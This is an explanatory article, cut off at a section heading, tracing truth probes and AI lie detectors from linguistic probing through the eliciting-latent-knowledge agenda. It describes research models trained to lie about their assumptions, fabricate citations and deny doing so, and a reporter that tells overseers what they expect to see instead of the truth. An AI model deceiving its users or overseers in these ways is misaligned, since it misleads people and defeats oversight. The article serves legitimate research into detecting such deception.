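# The origins of truth probes and AI lie detectors in language-model probing, hallucination detection and the eliciting-latent-knowledge agenda

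## Probes, hallucinations, lies and the eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a language model and predicts whether a statement is true. Researchers built the first ones in the early 2020s and now use similar classifiers as experimental detectors of lies and made-up facts. The idea has several sources. Since the mid-2010s, computational linguists had trained classifiers on the internal states of neural networks to find out how much grammar the networks had learned. People working on chatbots wanted a warning when an answer was probably wrong. And in December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making advanced AI systems do what people intend, posed a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK): how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Today's lie detectors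 look like a direct response to ELK, but that resemblance doesn't show that they came from it.

### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain the process with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is called attention, and then puts each token's vector through a small neural network. The last token's vector at the last layer determines the prediction for the next word, and "Louisiana" should get a much higher probability than "banana". The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and has thousands of entries in real models.

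A probe is a second, much smaller model. Researchers freeze the language model, run labelled sentences through it, save the activations at some layer (often those of the last token), and train the probe to predict the label from those activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

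score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Training consists of finding the w and b that give the smallest error on the labelled examples.

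Suppose activations had only three entries, and training had produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and b = −0.6. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" yields h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The score is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 2.0, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. "Penguins can fly" yields h = (−0.5, 1.0, 0.2), a score of −1.3 and a probability of 0.21. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, called a "truth direction" because the further an activation lies along w, the higher the probe's probability that the statement is true. A simple way to find such a direction without minimising error is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones.

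A probe's high accuracy shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that later layers may never use the information a probe finds. The probe may also have learned a confounder, another property that correlates with the label in the training data.

Turning a detector's scores into verdicts requires a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. Researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the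 AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold in use. That choice matters a great deal to anyone monitoring a million honest answers a day, because even a low false-alarm rate would flag many of them.

### Truth, belief, confidence and intent

A detector with a good AUROC could be tracking any of at least four things, which tend to be correlated on ordinary test data.

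Truth depends on the world, while belief is what the model represents as true, so the two differ wherever the model has learned something false. Probe builders seldom see this difference because they need settled, unambiguous facts for their labels, and a good model gets those facts right. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that truth in such data also coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by most Westerners. A probe trained on the data could be tracking any of them.

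Confidence is how certain a model is about a claim. A model should have almost no confidence about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, though the claim is either true or false. Researchers often measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to an answer, but a false answer can also get a high probability. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers. The models then assigned a higher probability to the false answer to the next question than to the true one.

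Intent to deceive is a separate matter, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. A car dealer asked about past accidents, for example, may reply that the car passed its inspection last month. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive in this way, which leaves a truth probe no falsehood to detect. A probe can also flag deception where there is no lie. Some researchers train probes to separate honest from deceptive instructions, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which such probes still told the instructions apart when the text being examined gave no answer. That text contained no lie, so the probes must have been detecting the instruction.

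Of these four, belief needs the most care because the definition of a lie depends on it. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan hold that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal does not settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in at least some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. They propose to treat an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across negations and rewordings, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use the representation in producing its output, which probe accuracy alone cannot establish.

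Experimenters use cruder tests. Von Klinski and colleagues sample five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and treat a consistent answer as its default belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model, when instructed to deceive, answers wrongly on a statement it otherwise answers correctly. Both tests meet the minimum requirement of inferring the model's belief from evidence other than the suspect reply.

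Two examples show the difference between a hallucination and a lie. In the first, a user asks a model for papers on an obscure topic, and the model produces a plausible title, pair of authors and year for a paper that doesn't exist. This is a hallucination, which means false or unsupported output, whether or not anything inside the model marks it as false.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give an example of a lie in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained a model to assume that its user is a woman and to deny making that assumption. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asks directly whether the model thinks they are a man or a woman, it again reasons that the user is female, but answers that it has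 no information about the user's gender. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model believes according to an independent test, and here the translation is that test.

The same false statement can be a lie or a hallucination. Cooney and colleagues also trained a model to fabricate academic citations about AI safety, to reason openly about doing so, and to deny it when asked. A fake citation from that model looks just like one from a model that is hallucinating. A detector of falsehoods would ideally flag both, but a lie detector should flag only the deliberate fabrication.

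Researchers disagree about whether a model is lying when it says something false in a role. A model told to play a staunch conspiracy theorist, then asked about the 1969 Moon landing, will answer that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set. Von Klinski and colleagues call this a lie because it contradicts the assistant's default belief. They say they chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same falsehood whatever happened inside the model. Cooney and colleagues are more hesitant, because a model deep in a role may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it is not lying. The same transcript can therefore have opposite labels in two datasets, which makes scores from the two hard to compare.

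It is also hard to confirm that a model trained to lie is actually lying. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or have learned the reply as a reflex with no belief behind it. To rule out these possibilities, an experimenter must demonstrate the hidden belief, which Cooney and colleagues concede is already a form of lie detection. The available test cases are therefore limited to lies that someone could already detect.

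### The eliciting-latent-knowledge problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), known as the ELK report, starts from the cases that nobody has a way to detect. In its example, an AI system operates the locks and machinery of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The core of the system is a predictor, a learned model that uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

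A video may appear to show that the diamond is safe when a robber has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The people have only the footage, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation to predict that misleading footage correctly.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example clumsy break-ins that anyone can follow on video. They hope it will still answer honestly in cases nobody can follow.

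Two different reporters could do equally well in training. The direct translator maps the predictor's internal variables on to human concepts like "diamond" and "room" and answers from those. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. On easy cases, human opinion matches the truth, so neither reporter makes errors and training does not favour the honest one. If the labellers make even one mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. If the diamond is later stolen in a way that people can't detect from the video, the direct translator reports that it is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

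Much of the report looks for a training method that favours honest translation over mimicking a person. One author plays a "builder" who proposes a method, and another plays a "breaker" who looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. If the builder penalises complicated reporters, the breaker imagines a predictor so large that honest translation is more complicated than mimicking a person. The builder can also penalise reporters whose answers to different inputs are inconsistent, but the breaker then imagines a reporter that has learned to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues thought this last counterexample was far from conclusive, and still considered consistency a promising approach.

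One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal in this game, which is a much harsher standard than engineers normally apply. One reason for it is that a method that works on human-level systems may stop working soon afterwards, and if progress is fast there may be no time to find another. The failures may also be hard to study in advance, because they appear only once a system can outwit the people checking it. Finally, researchers can try many methods on paper against simple imaginary cases in the time it takes to run one experiment. Real networks may never behave like the breaker's inventions, and Christiano and colleagues grant that simple methods might work in practice, but they did not want to depend on that. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

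The report is less about lying than its later reputation suggests. The question for the reporter is about the diamond, and Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage that such questions concern the outside world and avoid the issue of whether the AI is "lying". The Alignment Research Center's accompanying announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Probes are only a minor part of the report. An appendix on interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, discusses the possibility of finding a single neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room and simply looking at it. It describes the hard cases as those where no such simple reading exists.

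Within two years, other researchers had restated the problem in terms of probes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of ELK as finding patterns in a network's activations that track the truth even where the output does not. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted linear probes on prompts with "Alice" instead, then applied the probes to the "Bob" prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. This is good evidence that a model can still represent an answer it does not give. The experiment differs considerably from the SmartVault problem, though, because the researchers knew the right answers and had trained the errors in themselves.

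### What an agenda can take credit for

Mallen and colleagues cite Christiano and colleagues for the problem and a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio for the probe. Asking whether their work "comes from" ELK invites a yes or a no where neither will do. An agenda can deserve credit for any of five things:

1. The instrument, here a linear classifier on a frozen model's activations.
2. The training data, such as lists of true and false statements, or transcripts of honest and deceptive behaviour. This counts for more than it sounds: von Klinski and colleagues compared eight existing probes, all linear, and found that they differed mainly in their training data.
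3. The question asked. "Is this noun plural?" and "Does the model know that its answer is wrong?" can share every line of code.
4. The way of testing, for instance training a probe where people can check the answers and scoring it where the model's output is unreliable.
5. The people and money. The Alignment Research Center paid $70,000 to eight people in the first round of a competition for ELK proposals.

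Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that two of the early truth probes failed in very basic ways. In the published version, they thank the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, for the use of its computers, and list Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, two backers of AI-safety work, among their funders. AI-safety money therefore paid for part of the criticism, but support from people who worry about AI is not the same as support from the ELK agenda, which was one small project among many.

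Three tests help to judge whether one piece of work deserves credit for a later one. Dates are the firmest, but they can only rule out influence, as when a method from 2018 predates a report from 2021. The second test is what researchers say they built on. For example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, credits the Alignment Research Center with the problem and Collin Burns and colleagues with the method it was extending. Citations can be mere courtesy, though, and a missing one proves little. The third test is whether the later work would probably have appeared without the earlier work. This calls for judgement, and the best evidence is that people with no tie to the agenda were building much the same thing at the same time for their own reasons.

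The cases, with their dates (the ELK report appeared in December 2021):

- 2016 to 2022: linguistic probing classifiers
- 2020 to 2023: predicting correctness from hidden states, from dialogue calibration to SAPLMA
- December 2022: contrast-consistent search, the method closest to ELK
- June 2023: inference-time intervention, which steers a model towards true answers
- from October 2023: truth directions
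- from 2023: hallucination detectors built on hidden states
- from 2024: deception probes

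## Linguistic probing classifiers, 2016 to 2022

The first researchers to train classifiers on the inner workings of neural networks were studying grammar and image recognition. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 papers, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. These researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words, to predict properties such as part of speech or tense. Until then, researchers had mostly judged embeddings by whether they improved a larger system, which reveals little about what the vectors contain. Barez and colleagues point to a related study from 1991, in which Jeffrey Elman analysed the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, though he used no classifier.

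### Three experiments of 2016

In 2016 several groups independently applied classifiers, previously used on word embeddings, to the inner layers of deep networks. Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight did this for machine translation. Some older translation systems had grammar built in, but the neural systems replacing them learned everything from pairs of sentences. To test whether such a system learns the grammar of the source language anyway, Shi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of a trained translation network to predict grammatical properties of whole sentences and single words. A follow-up, *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), found that the syntactic information translation networks learn differs substantially from what a conventional grammar-based parser captures. The parser scored lower overall but often did well on sentences where the networks did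 badly.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, chose properties that need no linguist to label them: how long a sentence is, which words it contains and in what order. They compared two ways of turning a sentence into one vector. One simply averages the embeddings of its words. The other uses an LSTM, a network that reads the words in sequence, trained to compress a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct it. From 200,000 Wikipedia sentences they made three tasks for a classifier with one hidden layer:

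- Length: sort the sentence into one of eight length ranges. Always guessing the commonest range gives 20%.
- Content: given the sentence vector and a word's embedding, decide whether the word is in the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.
- Order: given the sentence vector and the embeddings of two of its words, decide which came first. Guessing again gives 50%.

The LSTM vectors did well, scoring 82% to 87% on length at all but the smallest vector sizes and up to 91% on order. Surprisingly, the averages scored 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order. An average is the same whatever order the words come in, so it should contain no information about order.

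Adi and colleagues found the cause of both results. The entries of word embeddings scatter around zero, so averaging more embeddings gives a vector closer to zero, and the classifier could infer the number of words from the vector's size. For word order, they withheld the sentence vector and gave the classifier only the two word embeddings. Accuracy fell by only about three points, so almost all of the high score had come from something other than the sentence vector. The classifier had mostly learned which words tend to precede which others in English, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence.

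The name "probe" comes from computer vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points. For an activation h at layer k, the probe computes

f(h) = softmax(W h + b)

where W has one row of weights for each possible label, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels this amounts to the sigmoid probe of the previous section. Alain and Bengio acknowledge a precedent from 2011, when Montavon and colleagues compressed the features at each layer of a network and fitted a linear classifier to the result.

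Alain and Bengio started from a puzzle in information theory. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, so the last layer of a network contains no more information about whether a photograph shows a lion than the raw pixels do. Yet the last layer is far more useful. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of the computer file that encodes it. The printout contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion only from the picture. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract the answer from a layer.

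In ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, the probe's error was 99% on the raw input, then fell almost steadily from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. But a probe can evidently do well even on a network that has learned nothing. In a small network for handwritten digits, probes on the layers cut the error from 8% to 2% before any training, when the weights were still random.

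These probes predicted the same labels as the network itself. Alain and Bengio noted that one could train probes on any other labels to test whether a given point in the network contains information about a chosen factor. Truth probes use this method with truth as the factor.

### How a probing experiment runs

Within five years the procedure was routine enough for Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, to package it as software. A typical experiment goes like this:

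1. Freeze the model. If the probe's training altered the model, the experiment would measure something the experimenter had put there.
2. Choose a property and collect labelled examples. The standard test case is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which linguists gave every word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.
3. Choose the layer and the token. A part of speech belongs to one word, so the probe reads that word's activation. A grammatical relation between two words requires both activations, and a property of a whole sentence requires a single vector that represents the sentence. Many studies repeat the experiment at every layer.
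4. Train the probes, usually of several kinds and sizes. The numbers multiply quickly: 12 layers, 2 properties, 2 kinds of probe and 50 settings for each make 2,400 probes.
5. Score each probe on examples it has not seen.
6. Compare the score with a baseline.

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) probed BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, was right 93.5% of the time, and their probe for fine-grained parts of speech was right 89.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common label gives 86.1% for named entities and only 13.2% for parts of speech, so the part-of-speech probe improved far more on its baseline despite its lower accuracy.

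A tougher baseline is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes on an untrained network predicted parts of speech almost as accurately as probes on a trained one. The gap became clear only when they trained the probes on much less data.

### Does the score belong to the model or the probe?

A probe is itself trained, so if an activation preserves the identity of each word, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough examples can learn any labelling of the words, including one the model has never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore preferred to think of probes as craftspeople rather than thermometers, because their results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

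To measure the skill separately, they invented the control task. The experimenter draws a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and relabels the whole collection accordingly. "Bank" might get tag 17 wherever it appears, whether it means a riverside or a lender. The model cannot have learned these tags because the experimenter has only just made them up. A probe can therefore succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The useful quantity is the difference between the two scores:

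selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 network that gives each word a vector depending on its context. For part-of-speech tagging from its first contextual layer, they found:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
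| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The multilayer probes scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the meaningless one. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy, so most of those units had only added capacity for memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe memorised enough to get 71% of the random tags right.

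Hewitt and Liang also found that in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this error much less often. They suggest that the multilayer probe detected the plural ending and the capitalised name separately and combined them to choose the tag, in which case the answer came partly from the probe itself.

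Selectivity can also change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Word identity is probably easier to read from the layer nearer the input, and a probe can tag many words correctly by memorising, for example, that "table" is usually a noun.

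The results don't always favour linear probes. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on grammatically. The simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, and some of that gap remained when they tuned the larger probes for selectivity. Some information about sentence structure may not be available in linear form.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs controls but raised two objections. The first was that random tags produce an unnatural task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. They also argued that anyone who wants to know how much information an activation contains should use the most powerful probe available, because a weak one gives an underestimate.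 They proposed their own control, which compares the information in an activation with the information left after applying a simplifying function to it. Zhu and Rudzicz later showed that the two kinds of control are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

One problem with the advice to use powerful probes is that an activation preserving the whole sentence contains everything anyone could work out from the sentence. The most powerful probe would therefore find nearly every property in nearly every layer. For most purposes, how easily a property can be extracted is more interesting, and simple probes measure this.

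*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model to do the labelling instead of using a separate classifier. This method scored 74% on the random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, which made it appear the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Control tasks use random labels to isolate the probe's own contribution, but it is doubtful that they do so when the language model itself can help to learn those labels.

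### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to reach that accuracy. The measure can be explained with two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the activations for a million words. Only Alice has the tags, and she must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. This is about 0.01 bits for a probability of 99%, 1 bit for 50%, and 6.6 bits for 1%. Without a probe, sending one of the 45 possible tags would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

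Bob can decode the message only if he has the same probe, so the cost of the probe must go on the bill too. Voita and Titov did this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the tags, and weights that need little precision are cheap. A large probe that has memorised many arbitrary facts needs many precise weights and becomes expensive. In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends a small first batch of tags at full price, both sides train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

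total bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch, given a probe trained on all earlier batches)

Here t₁ is the number of tags in the first batch and K is the number of possible tags. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe becomes accurate after a few batches, so the rest of the message is short.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code was 85 kilobits long for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer, at 267 kilobits against 163.

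The variational method also discards units that a probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the probe for real tags on the first contextual layer ended with 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags ended with 272 and 260.

Voita and Titov's measure, code length, was also more stable than accuracy. They tried ten probe designs on ELMo's lowest layer. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of them, while code length was shorter on the real task for all ten. The accuracy ranking of the two upper layers could also flip when only the random starting point of the probe's training changed.

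### Information a model has but does not use

All of these refinements concern what information someone can extract from an activation, and they leave open whether the model uses it. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing: researchers train the model, save its activations, and then train the probe without reference to the model's original task. With Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy, he trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still recover the property, so a network can evidently carry information that its task doesn't require.

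Elazar and colleagues tested for use directly by removing the information and watching what happened, a method they called amnesic probing. They train a linear probe, take its weight vector w as the direction that encodes the property, and subtract from each activation the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

In the previous section's example, the three-entry probe had w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0) and b = −0.6, and "Paris is the capital of France" had the activation h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Since h · w is 2.6 and w · w is 1.89, the formula subtracts 1.376 times w from h and leaves (0.90, −0.31, −0.88). The dot product of this new activation with w is zero, so the score is just b, or −0.6. Every statement treated this way gets that same score, so the probe can no longer separate true statements from false ones.

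Removing one probe's directions is rarely enough, because a new probe will usually find the property along some other direction. Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe on the cleaned activations, removed its directions, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's final step, which predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

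| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
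| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because in this setting it could see the word it had to predict. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than five, so BERT was clearly using that information. Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing them made predictions very slightly better. When the researchers hid the target word, as in BERT's original training, BERT predicted about 58% of the words correctly. Removing the starts or ends of phrases then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than removing random directions did, which hints that BERT made some small use of phrase boundaries.

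The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions destroys almost all the information in them, and deleting random directions was nearly as damaging. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step to see whether performance recovered. It did for parts of speech, but it recovered to only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

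Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removing a property. Six properties are too few to support a strong conclusion, and Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues that found a connection when it measured how easily a property could be extracted, using Voita and Titov's description length. But when BERT could see the target word, probes identified phrase boundaries with more than 80% accuracy, and removing the boundary information did no harm, so a high probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

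Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after information is removed does not prove that a model ignored that information, since it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT used phrase boundaries at an earlier layer and no longer needed them by the last. In 2018 Mario Giulianelli and colleagues intervened in a different way, using a trained probe to change a model's behaviour, an early form of steering.

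Belinkov's review brought these criticisms together. He points out that researchers had described good probe scores as evidence of "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining the terms, and that a score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. He submitted the review in March 2021, nine months before the ELK report appeared. The linear probe, its standard procedure and its best-known safeguards already existed by then, so none of them originated with ELK.

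### Which safeguards survived in truth probes

Barez and colleagues' survey of November 2026 still recommends most of the practices the linguists worked out. It advises researchers to report control-task baselines, prefer the simplest adequate probe, test for causal effects, and show results across layers, random seeds and data splits. Some of the earlier researchers also contributed to the survey, with Yoshua Bengio as one of its senior advisers and Yanai Elazar as one of its authors.

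Builders of truth probes have followed this advice selectively. Most kept the linear probe, the held-out test data and the comparison of layers. SAPLMA, the true/false classifier of 2023, instead uses several hidden layers, a design that Hewitt and Liang had found to be very good at memorising. Some researchers also kept the causal test, though usually by pushing activations along a truth direction instead of using Elazar and colleagues' method of erasure. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, cite studies in which simple linear probes identify such a direction and let researchers manipulate it.

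Work on truth probes mostly left out control tasks and description length. Linguists still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but these did not carry over easily because, as Belinkov noted, they suit properties of words, and it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 statements, each appearing once, and an experimenter labels each one true or false at random. A large probe may memorise the training labels, but they don't help it predict the labels of new statements, so every probe will score about 50% on the test. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus about 50 points for every probe, so it would add no information beyond accuracy.

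A control task works only if the training and test data share something a probe could exploit, as they share words in tagging. For statements about cities, an experimenter could assign each city a random label and give that label to every statement about it. A probe that did well on those labels would be recognising cities, and might be doing the same on the real task.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that take hidden states from a model's written reasoning and predict which ones, when transplanted into another run, will let the model recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only the state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the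 same position. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. Researchers testing lie detectors have more often looked for confounders by changing the data, for instance by using new topics or negating the statements.

Whether a model uses the information a probe decodes matters less when the probe serves as an alarm than when it serves to explain the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues accept using probes to audit a model for information or to flag cases for closer inspection, but they reject using probe results alone to judge whether a model is safe or to claim that it relies on what the probe found. A deception detector can work on information that the model never uses, provided the information is reliably there. It would not support the claim that the model believes a statement to be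 false, at least by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which includes use. Relying on unused information is also risky in practice, because further training could remove it without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

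## Predicting correctness from hidden states, from dialogue calibration to SAPLMA

In 2020, while computational linguists were still arguing about control tasks, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a classifier on a chatbot's hidden states to predict whether the chatbot's answers were right. Their paper, *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, dealt with chatbots that confidently gave wrong answers rather than with grammar. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, for example, Facebook's BlenderBot replied, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

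They first posted the paper in December 2020, a year before the ELK report, and published a revised version in 2022. The figures below come from the revision, but the original title already referred to aligning a chatbot's responses with their "expected correctness".

### Chatbots that sound too sure

Mielke and colleagues wanted a chatbot's wording to match its chance of being right, which they call linguistic calibration. The chatbot would say "Obviously" only when it is usually right and "I'm not sure, but" when it is usually wrong. They wanted this because someone who doesn't know the answer may believe a false one stated confidently.

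BlenderBot was poorly calibrated. The researchers tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, and made it answer from memory. It was right 4.8% of the time. It sounded confident in 29% of its answers, but only about 14% of those were correct.

BlenderBot has an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the reply. The classifier, which Mielke and colleagues call a calibrator, works in three steps:

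1. Take the hidden states of the unmodified chatbot from both halves and pass each one through the same small layer of 256 units.
2. For each unit, keep only its largest value across all the tokens. This gives 256 numbers however long the question and answer are.
3. Feed those numbers to another small network, which outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

The calibrator was trained on 50,000 questions with BlenderBot's replies, and a reply was labelled correct if it contained an accepted answer. A second model then rewrote each reply in confident words if the calibrator's probability was above 0.375, and in doubtful words otherwise.

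The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly because BlenderBot sounded confident much less often. On 3,793 test questions, confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72, and those that were also correct fell from about 145 to 28. This is reasonable for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time, but it also means the calibrator identified few of the questions BlenderBot could answer.

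The design is recognisably a correctness probe, but Mielke and colleagues found that a calibrator could do about as well without the hidden states. They compared calibrators by their average log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the calibrator gave to the actual outcome (correct or incorrect). Lower is better, and a calibrator that gave every answer a 4.8% chance of being correct would score about 0.19. The full calibrator scored 0.165, and a separate BERT model given the words but none of BlenderBot's hidden states scored 0.164.

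A question's wording indicates how hard it is. Questions that began with "Who" or "Which", for example, were more likely to get a wrong answer. A classifier can therefore predict a chatbot's mistakes without detecting anything the chatbot represents about its own knowledge. Question difficulty is a confounder, just as word identity was for part-of-speech probes, although Mielke and colleagues did not describe it that way. They cite work on calibration, chatbots and human overconfidence but none of the probing studies, so they seem to have arrived at the classifier on hidden states independently.

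### Training a model to predict whether it knows

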